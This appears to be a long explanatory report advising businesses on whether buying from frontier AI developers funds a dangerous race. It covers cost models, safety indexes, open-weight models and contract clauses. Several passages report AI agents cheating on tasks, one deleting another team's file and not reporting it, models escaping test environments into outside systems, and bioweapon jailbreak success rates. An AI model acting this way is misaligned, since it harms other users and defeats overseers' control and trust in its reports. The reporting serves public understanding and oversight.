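The model so far leaves out the benefit of using AI. Let v be the value of using the product per dollar spent, after subtracting its price and what the buyer could have gained from the next-best option, such as hiring staff or using a non-frontier model. A purchase does more good than harm if v is greater than h. For the $10 million customer, the results are as follows.

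| Choice | Total if v is 60 cents | Total if v is 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | −$1 million | −$5 million |
| Switch to B | +$2 million | −$2 million |
| Buy from neither | 0 | 0 |

Switching to B can therefore be the best choice even though h_B is positive. The product's usefulness then justifies the purchase, as with the hospital that diagnoses rare diseases. B's carefulness only lowers the required benefit over the next-best way of doing a task, from 70 cents per dollar to 40 cents. The company could keep buying for the tasks that meet this threshold and cancel the rest.

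In these totals, a dollar gained by the buyer counts the same as a dollar of harm to strangers. Someone who doubts that it is acceptable for a company to put other people at risk for its own profit could count the company's gains at half their value. With v at 60 cents, switching to B would then produce a net loss of $1 million instead of a net gain of $2 million.

### What a careful developer can do with influence

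Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top". He thinks a company that builds AI responsibly and still succeeds can raise standards for the whole industry. In an October reply to a critic, he writes that this works much better for a company at the frontier (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). One of his examples is that Anthropic supported SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. SB 53 is a California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans.

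Some evidence supports his theory. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first safety framework, a policy on which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within a year. They may have had other reasons, including pressure from governments, but they at least had Anthropic's framework to copy.

AI companies' safety standards can also fall together. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison published by a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Some of the companies made their promises conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before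 governments have replaced it with a durable one.

Even if Amodei is right about the past, the next dollar may do little good. Anthropic is already at the frontier and has the attention of governments and rivals. Another 10% of revenue would pay for a lot of research but probably wouldn't give the company 10% more influence over lawmakers. A dollar may have bought far more influence when the company was small and might have dropped out of the race. Amodei could reply that staying at the frontier gets more expensive every year, and that Anthropic can't pay for the computing it has ordered unless its sales keep growing.

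The best case for a negative h is that a careful developer might help slow everyone down. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan have backed an international effort to develop ways of doing this. Suppose Anthropic earns an extra $800 million, about 1% of its annualised revenue, and this does $640 million of harm by speeding up AI. If an industry-wide slowdown would prevent $1 trillion of harm, the extra revenue only has to raise the chance of a slowdown by 0.064 percentage points to offset the harm it does.

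Nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and the probability could easily fall instead, because a richer Anthropic has more to lose from a slowdown. If the stakes are that high, speeding up AI probably also does more than 80 cents of harm per dollar.

Another problem with relying on the right company to win is that several companies can believe they are the right one. Fortune (2026) quotes Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and thinks that neither it nor OpenAI is acting responsibly. In his account, people at Anthropic understand the danger well but race anyway because they expect no rival to be as careful. If its rivals likewise expect Anthropic to be less careful than they are, all of the companies will speed up.

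### If conscientious buyers leave

A common argument against refusing to buy from any AI company is that only conscientious buyers will do it, which leaves the market to everyone else. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people most likely to demand improvements.

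In this example, a careful and a careless developer each have $10 billion in annual revenue. Customers who worry about safety provide $2 billion of the careful developer's revenue and $200 million of the careless one's. The table compares what happens if these customers all stop buying with what happens if they all buy from the careful developer, assuming nobody replaces them.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer | Careful developer's share |
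|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 billion | $10.0 billion | 50% |
| Worried customers buy from neither | $8.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 45% |
| Worried customers all choose the careful one | $10.2 billion | $9.8 billion | 51% |

Withholding does hurt the careful developer most, but it also takes $2.2 billion, or 11%, out of the race. The choice is between that reduction and six percentage points of market share for the careful developer. Anyone who prefers the market share has to believe that the influence it brings is worth more than the slower pace. The simple model already contains this trade-off, since h includes the good that a developer's influence does. Treating that good as a separate reason to stay would count it twice.

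Hirschman's point about complaints justifies staying only for customers who complain. If a bank has renewed its contract every year without mentioning safety, the developer loses no critic when the bank leaves. A bank that asks about safety before each renewal gives up some leverage by leaving, though it can still publish its reasons.

Conscientious buyers who switch to a more careful developer can also make rivals expect to gain or lose business because of their conduct. When some of the people boycotting OpenAI moved to Claude, both companies could see that conduct had affected sales. Customers who stop buying altogether don't reward the careful developer, and a developer that loses money whether or not it is careful has less reason to be careful. The effect of one contract is probably small, but the effect of a large group could be important.

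### Can a buyer tell who is safest?

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores on a four-point scale, where an A is worth 4.

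Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1. The tracker tests models instead of companies, and one of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, a model had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

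The table combines the index scores with cheating rates from Gray Swan and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on the tests.

| Developer | Index grade and score | Share of runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% each |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
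| Google | C (2.01) | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The two rankings put different companies first, and neither lead is large enough to show which company is safer. Anthropic is 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI in the index, but OpenAI scored higher in risk assessment, one of the six areas. Gray Swan averages the cheating rate over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The difference between Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra could come from a single scenario.

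Other testers would also count cheating differently. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses an automated monitor to detect this behaviour and treats its results as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

A low cheating rate is mainly evidence that an agent will do its own work properly, but it may also be evidence about greater dangers. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes a warning in its headline that the same fault will matter more where the stakes are higher. InternetUA's report mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Gray Swan also tests directly for catastrophic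 misuse. A single attempt to trick the model into helping with biological weapons had a 2.9% chance of success with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon.

But these tests cover finished products. A customer that replaces Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Neon gets an agent that cheats much less, but the money still goes to Google. The index is more useful for deciding which developer to fund, because the reviewers looked at how each company is governed and what it has promised to do.

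The index has weaknesses. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute publishes only their average grades, so a buyer can't tell how much they disagreed. The reviewers considered evidence only up to June 3, so the grades don't reflect the break-in at Hugging Face. A C+ also did not mean that a developer had its models under control. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's developers did not notice the Hugging Face attack while it was happening, and that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had recently got out of their test environments and onto the internet.

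Above all, neither rating measures how much a dollar speeds up the race. A developer could come first in both while growing faster than all its competitors. The ratings can help a buyer judge whether h is lower for one developer than for another, but they can't show that h is negative for any developer. The reviewers also gave no company more than a C− for existential safety, the area closest to catastrophic risk.

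Ratings are more useful for ruling out bad suppliers than for finding the best one. xAI failed the index, and its Grok model cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. A buyer that moves from Grok to Claude or GPT can be fairly confident of choosing a more careful developer, whereas one that moves between Claude and GPT can't.

### Does Anthropic deserve support?

Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, so the argument for buying from the safest company is usually an argument for buying Claude. That argument became harder to make in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally from a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute describes the earlier pledge as a promise to stop building models if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them.

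In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. There is a sensible reason not to promise a pause, since less careful developers might take the lead if Anthropic paused alone. But the pledge was one of the best reasons to think that a dollar paid to Anthropic did less harm than a dollar paid to a rival, because it limited what the money would fund. Customers now have to trust the company to make the right decision under heavy pressure to keep its sales growing. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse the change. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks there was less to lose, since in her view the company had always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbots could do now.

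Outside checks on Anthropic have been mixed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. According to Mowshowitz's October post, METR questioned the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

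In an assessment published in November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that Anthropic is speeding up the race. It doesn't show that each dollar now speeds up the race more, because Anthropic was also spending about five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as its average rate in 2025.

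The assessment can also be read in Anthropic's favour, since the company let outsiders examine its data and publish an unflattering result. However, it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that other developers could use it to speed up their own work. That may well be true, but because of the redactions, customers can't check the most important part.

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *Not a safe AI company* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit also accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken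 AI safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by November 24. The signatories include Christopher Kutz, a philosopher known for his work on complicity.

The signatories also include the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute, as well as David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers who together ranked Anthropic first. These positions are consistent because a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe, which is roughly Mowshowitz's view of Anthropic. The ranking helps a buyer choose between frontier developers, but a buyer deciding whether to pay any of them also needs to know whether the best is safe enough.

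Anthropic had answered similar criticism before the statement appeared. After Coxon resigned, it told City AM that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Amodei gave a fuller defence in his October reply to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had listed nine complaints. He regarded four of them, including the company's huge computing deals, as ordinary business. He admitted that Anthropic could have handled three others better, including one about a draft bill that would have overridden many state AI laws.

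He then listed decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, refuses to sell to companies based in China, and blocks many requests about biology because it has seen people try to misuse its models for weapons. Its refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude was a similar sacrifice. These decisions are better evidence of concern for safety than a written policy is, since a company that cared only about its reputation would look for cheaper ways to protect it. Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

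Judging by the list, Anthropic's influence plausibly does more good per dollar than most of its rivals' does. But few of the items slowed the development of more capable models, and judging by the draft bill, some of its influence may do harm. Believing that h is negative for Anthropic therefore requires a lot of confidence in decisions it hasn't made yet, such as whether it would accept a slowdown that meant losing the lead.

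A buyer without that confidence can still prefer Claude to other frontier models for work valuable enough to justify using one. But it has no reason to regard the payment as a contribution to safety, or to use Claude more than it needs to because Anthropic is careful. If Claude does a job only slightly better than the best non-frontier option, the buyer should choose the non-frontier option, even if it considers Anthropic the best frontier developer.

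## Do open-weight, older or smaller models avoid funding the race?

A company that gives up the newest frontier models but buys an older or smaller one from a developer such as OpenAI still funds that developer, though less if the model is cheaper. It can stop funding that developer by switching to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without paying the model's developer for each use, but some of the money may reach another company in the race.

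### Who gets paid

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays for hardware, electricity and staff. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, licenses its Kimi K3 model to companies for free internal use. Analysts cited by Outlook Business say few are likely to use it this way, because running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes so much computing power. Smaller models are more practical. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two of Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers.

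Larger installations usually need Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells the same chips to frontier developers and has agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Price of Entry to the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also committed $26 billion over five years to open-weight models. A firm that buys its own chips therefore still supports AI development through Nvidia's profits, but frontier developers earn nothing from the tasks the firm runs.

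Most firms will find it easier to rent the model from a host, a company that runs it and charges for use. Moonshot's licence requires a host to sign a separate agreement if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any twelve months. Interconnected notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold. In August 2026, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. If Google agreed to 30%, then for every $100 a customer spent on Kimi K3 through Google's cloud, $30 would go to Moonshot and $70 to Google, which owns part of Anthropic. A customer of a small independent host would pay nothing directly to Google.

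Other licences require less. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which requires no payment from hosts. Tunguz reports that hosts of the larger GLM-5.3 must pass a Z.ai security review if they have more than $10 billion in annual revenue.

Anthropic or OpenAI receives the whole payment for an older Claude or GPT model, apart from any reseller's cut. Businesses still buy these models. In November 2026, Databricks, whose software routes AI requests for thousands of companies, was tracking use of GPT-5 Nano, released in August 2025, and a group of older Claude models. The developer has already paid to train these models, so it can use any revenue left after running costs to train new ones. However, buyers who stay with an old model slightly reduce the reward for releasing a new one.

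Choosing a small model from a frontier developer reduces a customer's funding of the race only by lowering its bill. On a general capability index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, scored 149. That is about the same as the 150 scored by GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship seven months earlier, while the full GPT-5.4 scored 156. If a small model does the same work at a fifth of the price, a $10 million bill falls to $2 million. But developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so sales of the small model also help to justify the cost of the next large one.

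### How good, cheap and common are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimated a similar lag in September in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and put the best open model's price at 60% of the leading closed model's. Mozilla considers either kind of model good enough for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. In cybersecurity the lag was longer, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

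Price comparisons depend heavily on which models they include. In July, Tunguz (2026) found that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese-language report on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, gives average prices across business use of $0.13 per million tokens (words or parts of words) for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, a gap of about 81%.

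Menlo Ventures' survey *2026* (2026) finds that open models handle a growing share of American companies' AI use but receive a shrinking share of their spending. Menlo Ventures is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Other evidence includes traffic from Databricks' customers, reported in Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026); figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, reported in Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026); and data from Ramp, a business payments company, reported in Fortune (2026).

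| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Open models' share of tokens, Databricks customers (Blake) | 7.3%, July 2026 | 30.9%, November 2026 |
| Open models' share of tokens, Vercel (Gillin) | 7%, December 2025 | 56%, August 2026 |
| Open models' share of tokens, US companies (Menlo Ventures) | 11%, September 2025 | 19%, September 2026 |
| Open models' share of model spending, US companies (岳) | 6%, September 2025 | 4%, September 2026 |
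| AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms offering open models (Fortune) | 4.5%, January 2026 | 6.1%, July 2026 |

The figures for tokens differ so much partly because they cover different customers. Vercel's customers are mostly programmers, who can change models easily. Spending is a better measure of who funds the race, and it has moved the other way, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together receiving 69% of what companies spent on deploying AI in 2026, up from 50% a year before. Menlo Ventures has a financial interest in reporting that frontier developers are winning, but its numbers are consistent with one another. If open models process 19% of tokens at $0.13 per million and the rest cost $0.70 per million, open models receive about 4% of the money.

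The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor* cites Ramp data showing that 1% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers generate 80% of their enterprise revenue. If a few dozen large customers switched to open models, that revenue could fall more than if thousands of small firms did.

### A firm that moves 80% of its tasks

Suppose a firm pays Anthropic $10 million a year and moves 80% of its tasks to an open-weight model. If every task costs the same, it will then pay Anthropic $2 million. But firms usually move the easiest tasks. If each remaining task uses four times as many tokens as each task that moves, the remaining 20% made up half the original bill, and the firm still pays Anthropic $5 million.

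At the average prices in Menlo Ventures' survey, the work that moves will cost about 19% of what it did before.

| Situation | Paid to Anthropic | Paid for the open model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million |
| All tasks cost the same | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Remaining tasks cost four times as much | $5.0 million | $0.9 million | $5.9 million |
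| As above, but the firm spends its savings on Claude | $9.1 million | $0.9 million | $10.0 million |

In the third row, frontier developers lose $5 million if the firm uses its own machines or an independent host. If it rents Kimi K3 from Google and Google keeps 70%, Google gains about $650,000, so frontier developers as a group lose about $4.35 million.

Some companies have made or plan changes of roughly this size. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, made two Chinese open-weight models the default for its engineers and cut its AI spending by almost half, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the telecoms company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and plans to reach 70% within a year. Closed models' share of the work would then fall from 60% to 30%, which would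 halve what AT&T pays for them if its total use and their prices stayed the same.

Total use rarely stays the same, though. Between January and July, the dating app Tinder's forecast of its annual AI bill rose from $1 million to $10 million. At that rate, a firm that cut its frontier spending by 80% would be back where it started in about four months. A firm that wants to contribute less to the race should limit the dollars it spends on frontier models rather than set a target for the share of tasks it moves to other models, because it could meet that target while its frontier bill kept growing.

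### Effects on frontier developers

Open-weight models also affect what other customers pay. Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that when customers can easily switch between similar models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them. Patience adds that open models can limit prices without winning much of the market, because customers only need to be able to switch to them.

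In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $85 left from every $100 of sales after the cost of serving customers. If competition forced it to cut prices by 20% and customers used Claude as much as before, it would take in $80 and have $65 left, almost a quarter less for research and other costs. It would earn less from all its customers, including those who never tried an open model.

Lower prices could also bring in more business. If customers used 40% more at the lower price, Anthropic would take in $112, spend $21 on serving them and have $91 left. But a company that expected that response would probably have cut its prices already, at least if it had enough computers. So although frontier developers' revenue is still growing, open models probably leave them with less to spend on research than they would otherwise have.

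Developers can protect their revenue by selling products that are harder to replace than a model alone. Narayanan and Kapur expect them to build agents into customers' daily work, where the agents would learn how each team operates. A firm that wants to stay able to switch should be wary of such products, even when they're cheap.

Open models may also speed up releases. If a rival can match a new Claude model within four months and give the weights away, Anthropic can charge a high price for that model for only about four months. Releasing a better model lets it charge a high price again. Narayanan and Kapur describe developers as being on an "upgrade treadmill", reinvesting their revenue in training to stay ahead. Competition from open models therefore gives developers more reason to hurry, but it also reduces the money they have for training. Nobody has measured which effect is larger,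 but the lost money probably matters more in the long run because large training runs are so expensive.

#### Support for other racers

Switching to open models may strengthen developers that are also trying to reach the frontier. Chinese models account for 89% of what American companies spend on open models, and Moonshot's Kimi models alone account for 61%. Moonshot is preparing to go public, and investors will presumably value it more highly if large American companies rely on its models. Even free use can help a developer's reputation. Companies that get used to Meta's free Muse Spark Open may also later pay for Muse Wonder, the closed frontier model Meta released three days earlier.

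The direct payments are fairly small, however. When a customer moves $1 of work from Claude to an open model at the survey's average prices, it pays the host about 19 cents. If the host gives 30% of that to Moonshot, Moonshot receives less than 6 cents. If the open model instead cost 60% as much as Claude, Moonshot would receive 18 cents. Even at that higher price, the switch would make matters worse only if Moonshot did more than five times as much harm per dollar as Anthropic. This is possible, since Moonshot is smaller and lets anyone download its models, but a buyer would need a specific reason to believe it.

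Some open-weight developers may also have built their models partly by copying other companies' models. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, a technique called distillation. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). If the accusation is true, Kimi's customers benefit from Anthropic's research without paying for it. That makes frontier research less profitable, which may slow it, but buying Kimi also rewards a competitor for catching up cheaply by breaking Anthropic's rules. Buyers have no practical way to check how a developer trained its model.

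### Safety costs

Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The Kimi K3 licence lets users modify the model and requires them to obey the law, but Moonshot can't see what they do on their own computers. Anthropic can block a Claude user who seems to be designing a weapon, or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas no developer can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

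This danger already exists in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. The attacks covered six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. Closed models could do this months earlier, but their developers can watch for suspicious requests. The lag of six to seven months gives defenders some time to prepare before everyone has a similar tool.

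Some open-weight developers also publish little about any tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A buyer can run its own tests for accuracy and security, but few companies have the expertise to test for catastrophic misuse. A buyer that switches to such a model to avoid funding frontier developers may therefore have less information about the model it uses.

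The buyer's responsibility for this depends on what its choice encourages. A hospital that downloads a model already available to everyone gives criminals nothing they didn't have. The download matters mainly if it helps fund or encourage the release of a more dangerous model next year. A buyer can reduce that effect by choosing the least capable open model that does the job. A model used to sort invoices, for example, doesn't need to be able to write attacks on browsers.

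Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can inspect these models. Researchers can study a model's inner workings and repeat each other's tests without asking its developer for permission, which may uncover faults that the developer missed or hid. But weights alone don't reveal how a developer trained the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

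A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. A company that runs such a model pays neither a frontier developer nor one trying to catch up, and outsiders can check far more of how the model was made than if only the weights were released. But the model is much weaker than Kimi K3, so it suits only simpler tasks.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on a few companies and governments. Anthropic's Fable was unavailable outside the United States for about three weeks in June 2026 after an American export order, according to Tunguz. A European bank running an open model on its own machines could have kept using it, because nobody else could switch off the bank's copy. The bank might still depend on a Chinese developer for the next version.

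## What safety terms can a buyer put in a contract?

A company that keeps buying from a frontier developer can ask for contract terms that require the developer to protect people other than the customer. Standard contracts contain almost no such terms.

### What the standard terms cover

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, businesses get Claude "as is", with no promise that its answers are accurate or that the service will stay up. Anthropic promises not to train models on customers' data and to defend customers sued for infringing intellectual property by using Claude. For most other breaches, it owes at most what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits.

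OpenAI set a similar limit in its May 2025 agreement, with exceptions for gross negligence and deliberate misconduct. It promised that its services would work largely as documented, and customers could ask once a year for its latest independent security audit. Customers could leave if an update materially weakened the service's functions or security, but they had only five business days to decide. A new agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, and customers could still leave over reduced functions in August, according to *OpenAI business terms* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Google sells Gemini to businesses mainly through its cloud contracts, and has promised since 2023 to defend customers against copyright claims over its models' training data and output.

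All these promises protect the customer. The standard terms also protect other people from the customer, who must obey the developer's usage policy and so may not, for example, use the model to attack a power station. But the developer makes no promise about how it will train and test its next model. Advice to buyers omits such a promise too. Savine's *"Trust the AI" is the wrong question* tells companies to protect themselves by prohibiting advertising, data sharing and the use of their prompts for training.

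A developer's published safety framework may not be part of its contract with customers. Anthropic's terms list the documents that make up the whole agreement. The list includes the usage policy and the price list but not the safety framework, so Anthropic could abandon the framework without breaching its contract with a customer. Anthropic emails customers when it changes its commercial terms, usage policy and three other documents, but the framework isn't one of them.

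### Clauses that protect other people

The most basic clause would require the developer to follow a specified version of its safety framework. If the contract refers to the framework "as updated", the developer can weaken the framework and still comply. For example, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. If a customer had signed a two-year contract that January with the current version attached, Anthropic would still have been obliged to that customer to pause when the framework's conditions for pausing were met. Breaches are hard to detect, because outsiders rarely see whether a developer's staff ran a test properly. The buyer would have to rely on auditors, whistleblowers and perhaps a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive.

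A customer can much more easily check whether a developer has given notice before weakening its framework, by comparing the public version with its own copy. The two sides may disagree about what counts as weakening, so the contract should give examples, such as removing a test, raising the level of danger at which the developer must act, or replacing "we will" with "we aim to".

A third clause would require prompt notice of serious incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The deadline should run from when the developer learns of the incident, because OpenAI's developers didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. A buyer may never find out about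 an incident that the developer hides, so it would be simpler to require the developer to tell customers whenever it reports an incident to a public authority, since the date of that report may come out later. The developer could reasonably leave out technical details that would help attackers.

Customers could also ask for independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's yearly security audits are a useful precedent, although they examine how well the company protects its services and data, not whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A buyer may not notice that a report is superficial, so the clause should require the developer to say who did the evaluation, what they were allowed to examine and what the developer removed from the report. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was more useful because METR said how much evidence the company had redacted.

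Notice of model changes mostly helps the buyer, which needs time to test a new version. It also helps other people if it covers changes to the safeguards against misuse. A buyer can check for such changes by sending the model the same set of dangerous requests every week. Suppose the set has 200 requests and the model normally answers about 4 of them. If it answers 10 one week, the buyer has good reason to ask what changed, because chance alone would produce a result that bad less than 1% of the time. But OpenAI's 2025 agreement forbade customers to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations", so a buyer should get written permission before running such tests.

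Finally, the buyer needs a right to leave without penalty if the developer drops a commitment. Customers on Anthropic's standard terms can already leave at any time, so this clause matters mainly to those who have promised to spend a minimum amount. The buyer decides when to use it, so it requires no more investigation than the other clauses do. OpenAI already lets customers leave when it weakens their security, and a buyer could ask for the same right if OpenAI weakens its safety framework.

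A short version combining several of these terms might read as follows.

> The supplier will follow the version of its safety framework attached to this contract. It will tell the customer at least 30 days before it weakens or removes any commitment in that framework, and within 72 hours of reporting a serious safety incident to a public authority. If the supplier weakens or breaks a commitment, the customer may end this contract within 90 days of finding out. The customer will then pay only for what it has used, and may say publicly why it left. This clause overrides any later change to the supplier's standard terms.

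The period is ninety days, rather than OpenAI's five business days, because a bank can't assess a new safety framework and find another supplier in a week. The last sentence is needed because Anthropic can change its standard terms by posting new ones 30 days in advance. A lawyer would also want to define "serious" and name someone to settle disputes over what counts as weakening.

### Standards a contract can cite

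Buyers can take some definitions from public documents. Several already describe what a careful developer should do, though their legal force varies.

| Standard | Status in early December 2026 | What a contract could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025; voluntary; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models; incident reports within 2–15 days, depending on the harm |
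| EU model clauses for buying AI | Updated March 2025; optional, written for public bodies | Wording on documentation, human oversight and audits |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A duty to follow a published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | An outside auditor and oversight by the board |

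The EU code is voluntary, but developers sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and has allowed the European Commission to fine them since August 2026. The code mostly has developers send their reports to the EU's AI Office, so a contract that only required the developer to follow the code would give the buyer little to read. The buyer should also ask for a summary of each report.

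The EU's model procurement clauses cover only the AI system that a public body is buying. A city that used them to buy a Gemini chatbot for housing applications could demand records about the chatbot, but the clauses wouldn't cover the more powerful model that Google was training at the time. The city would have to adapt the wording to cover Google's conduct as a whole.

California's law is probably the best starting point for a private buyer. It already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so making the same promise in a contract should create little extra work for them. The contract would let the buyer enforce that promise itself, whereas only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

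A buyer is safer copying the wording of these laws into the contract than requiring the developer to "comply with SB 53". Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. If a court struck down SB 53, a promise to comply with it might become worthless, but duties written out in the contract could survive. The law's duties could also change because California, New York and Illinois let developers meet some state requirements by following substantially equivalent federal standards, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

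Illinois requires large developers to have their safety work independently audited, but California and New York don't. Moses reports that California has created a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, but the state has until May 2027 to decide who qualifies. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed making outside oversight mandatory and giving the state power to shut down AI in an emergency, according to Rubio-Licht's *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (2026). A contract signed this winter could commit both sides to renegotiate if California adopts these rules.

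#### The White House accord

The accord also provides for outside audits, as one of four layers of control that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to. Each company is supposed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the whole system. The agreement creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that President Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

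In early December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on December 31 and still have no findings a year later.

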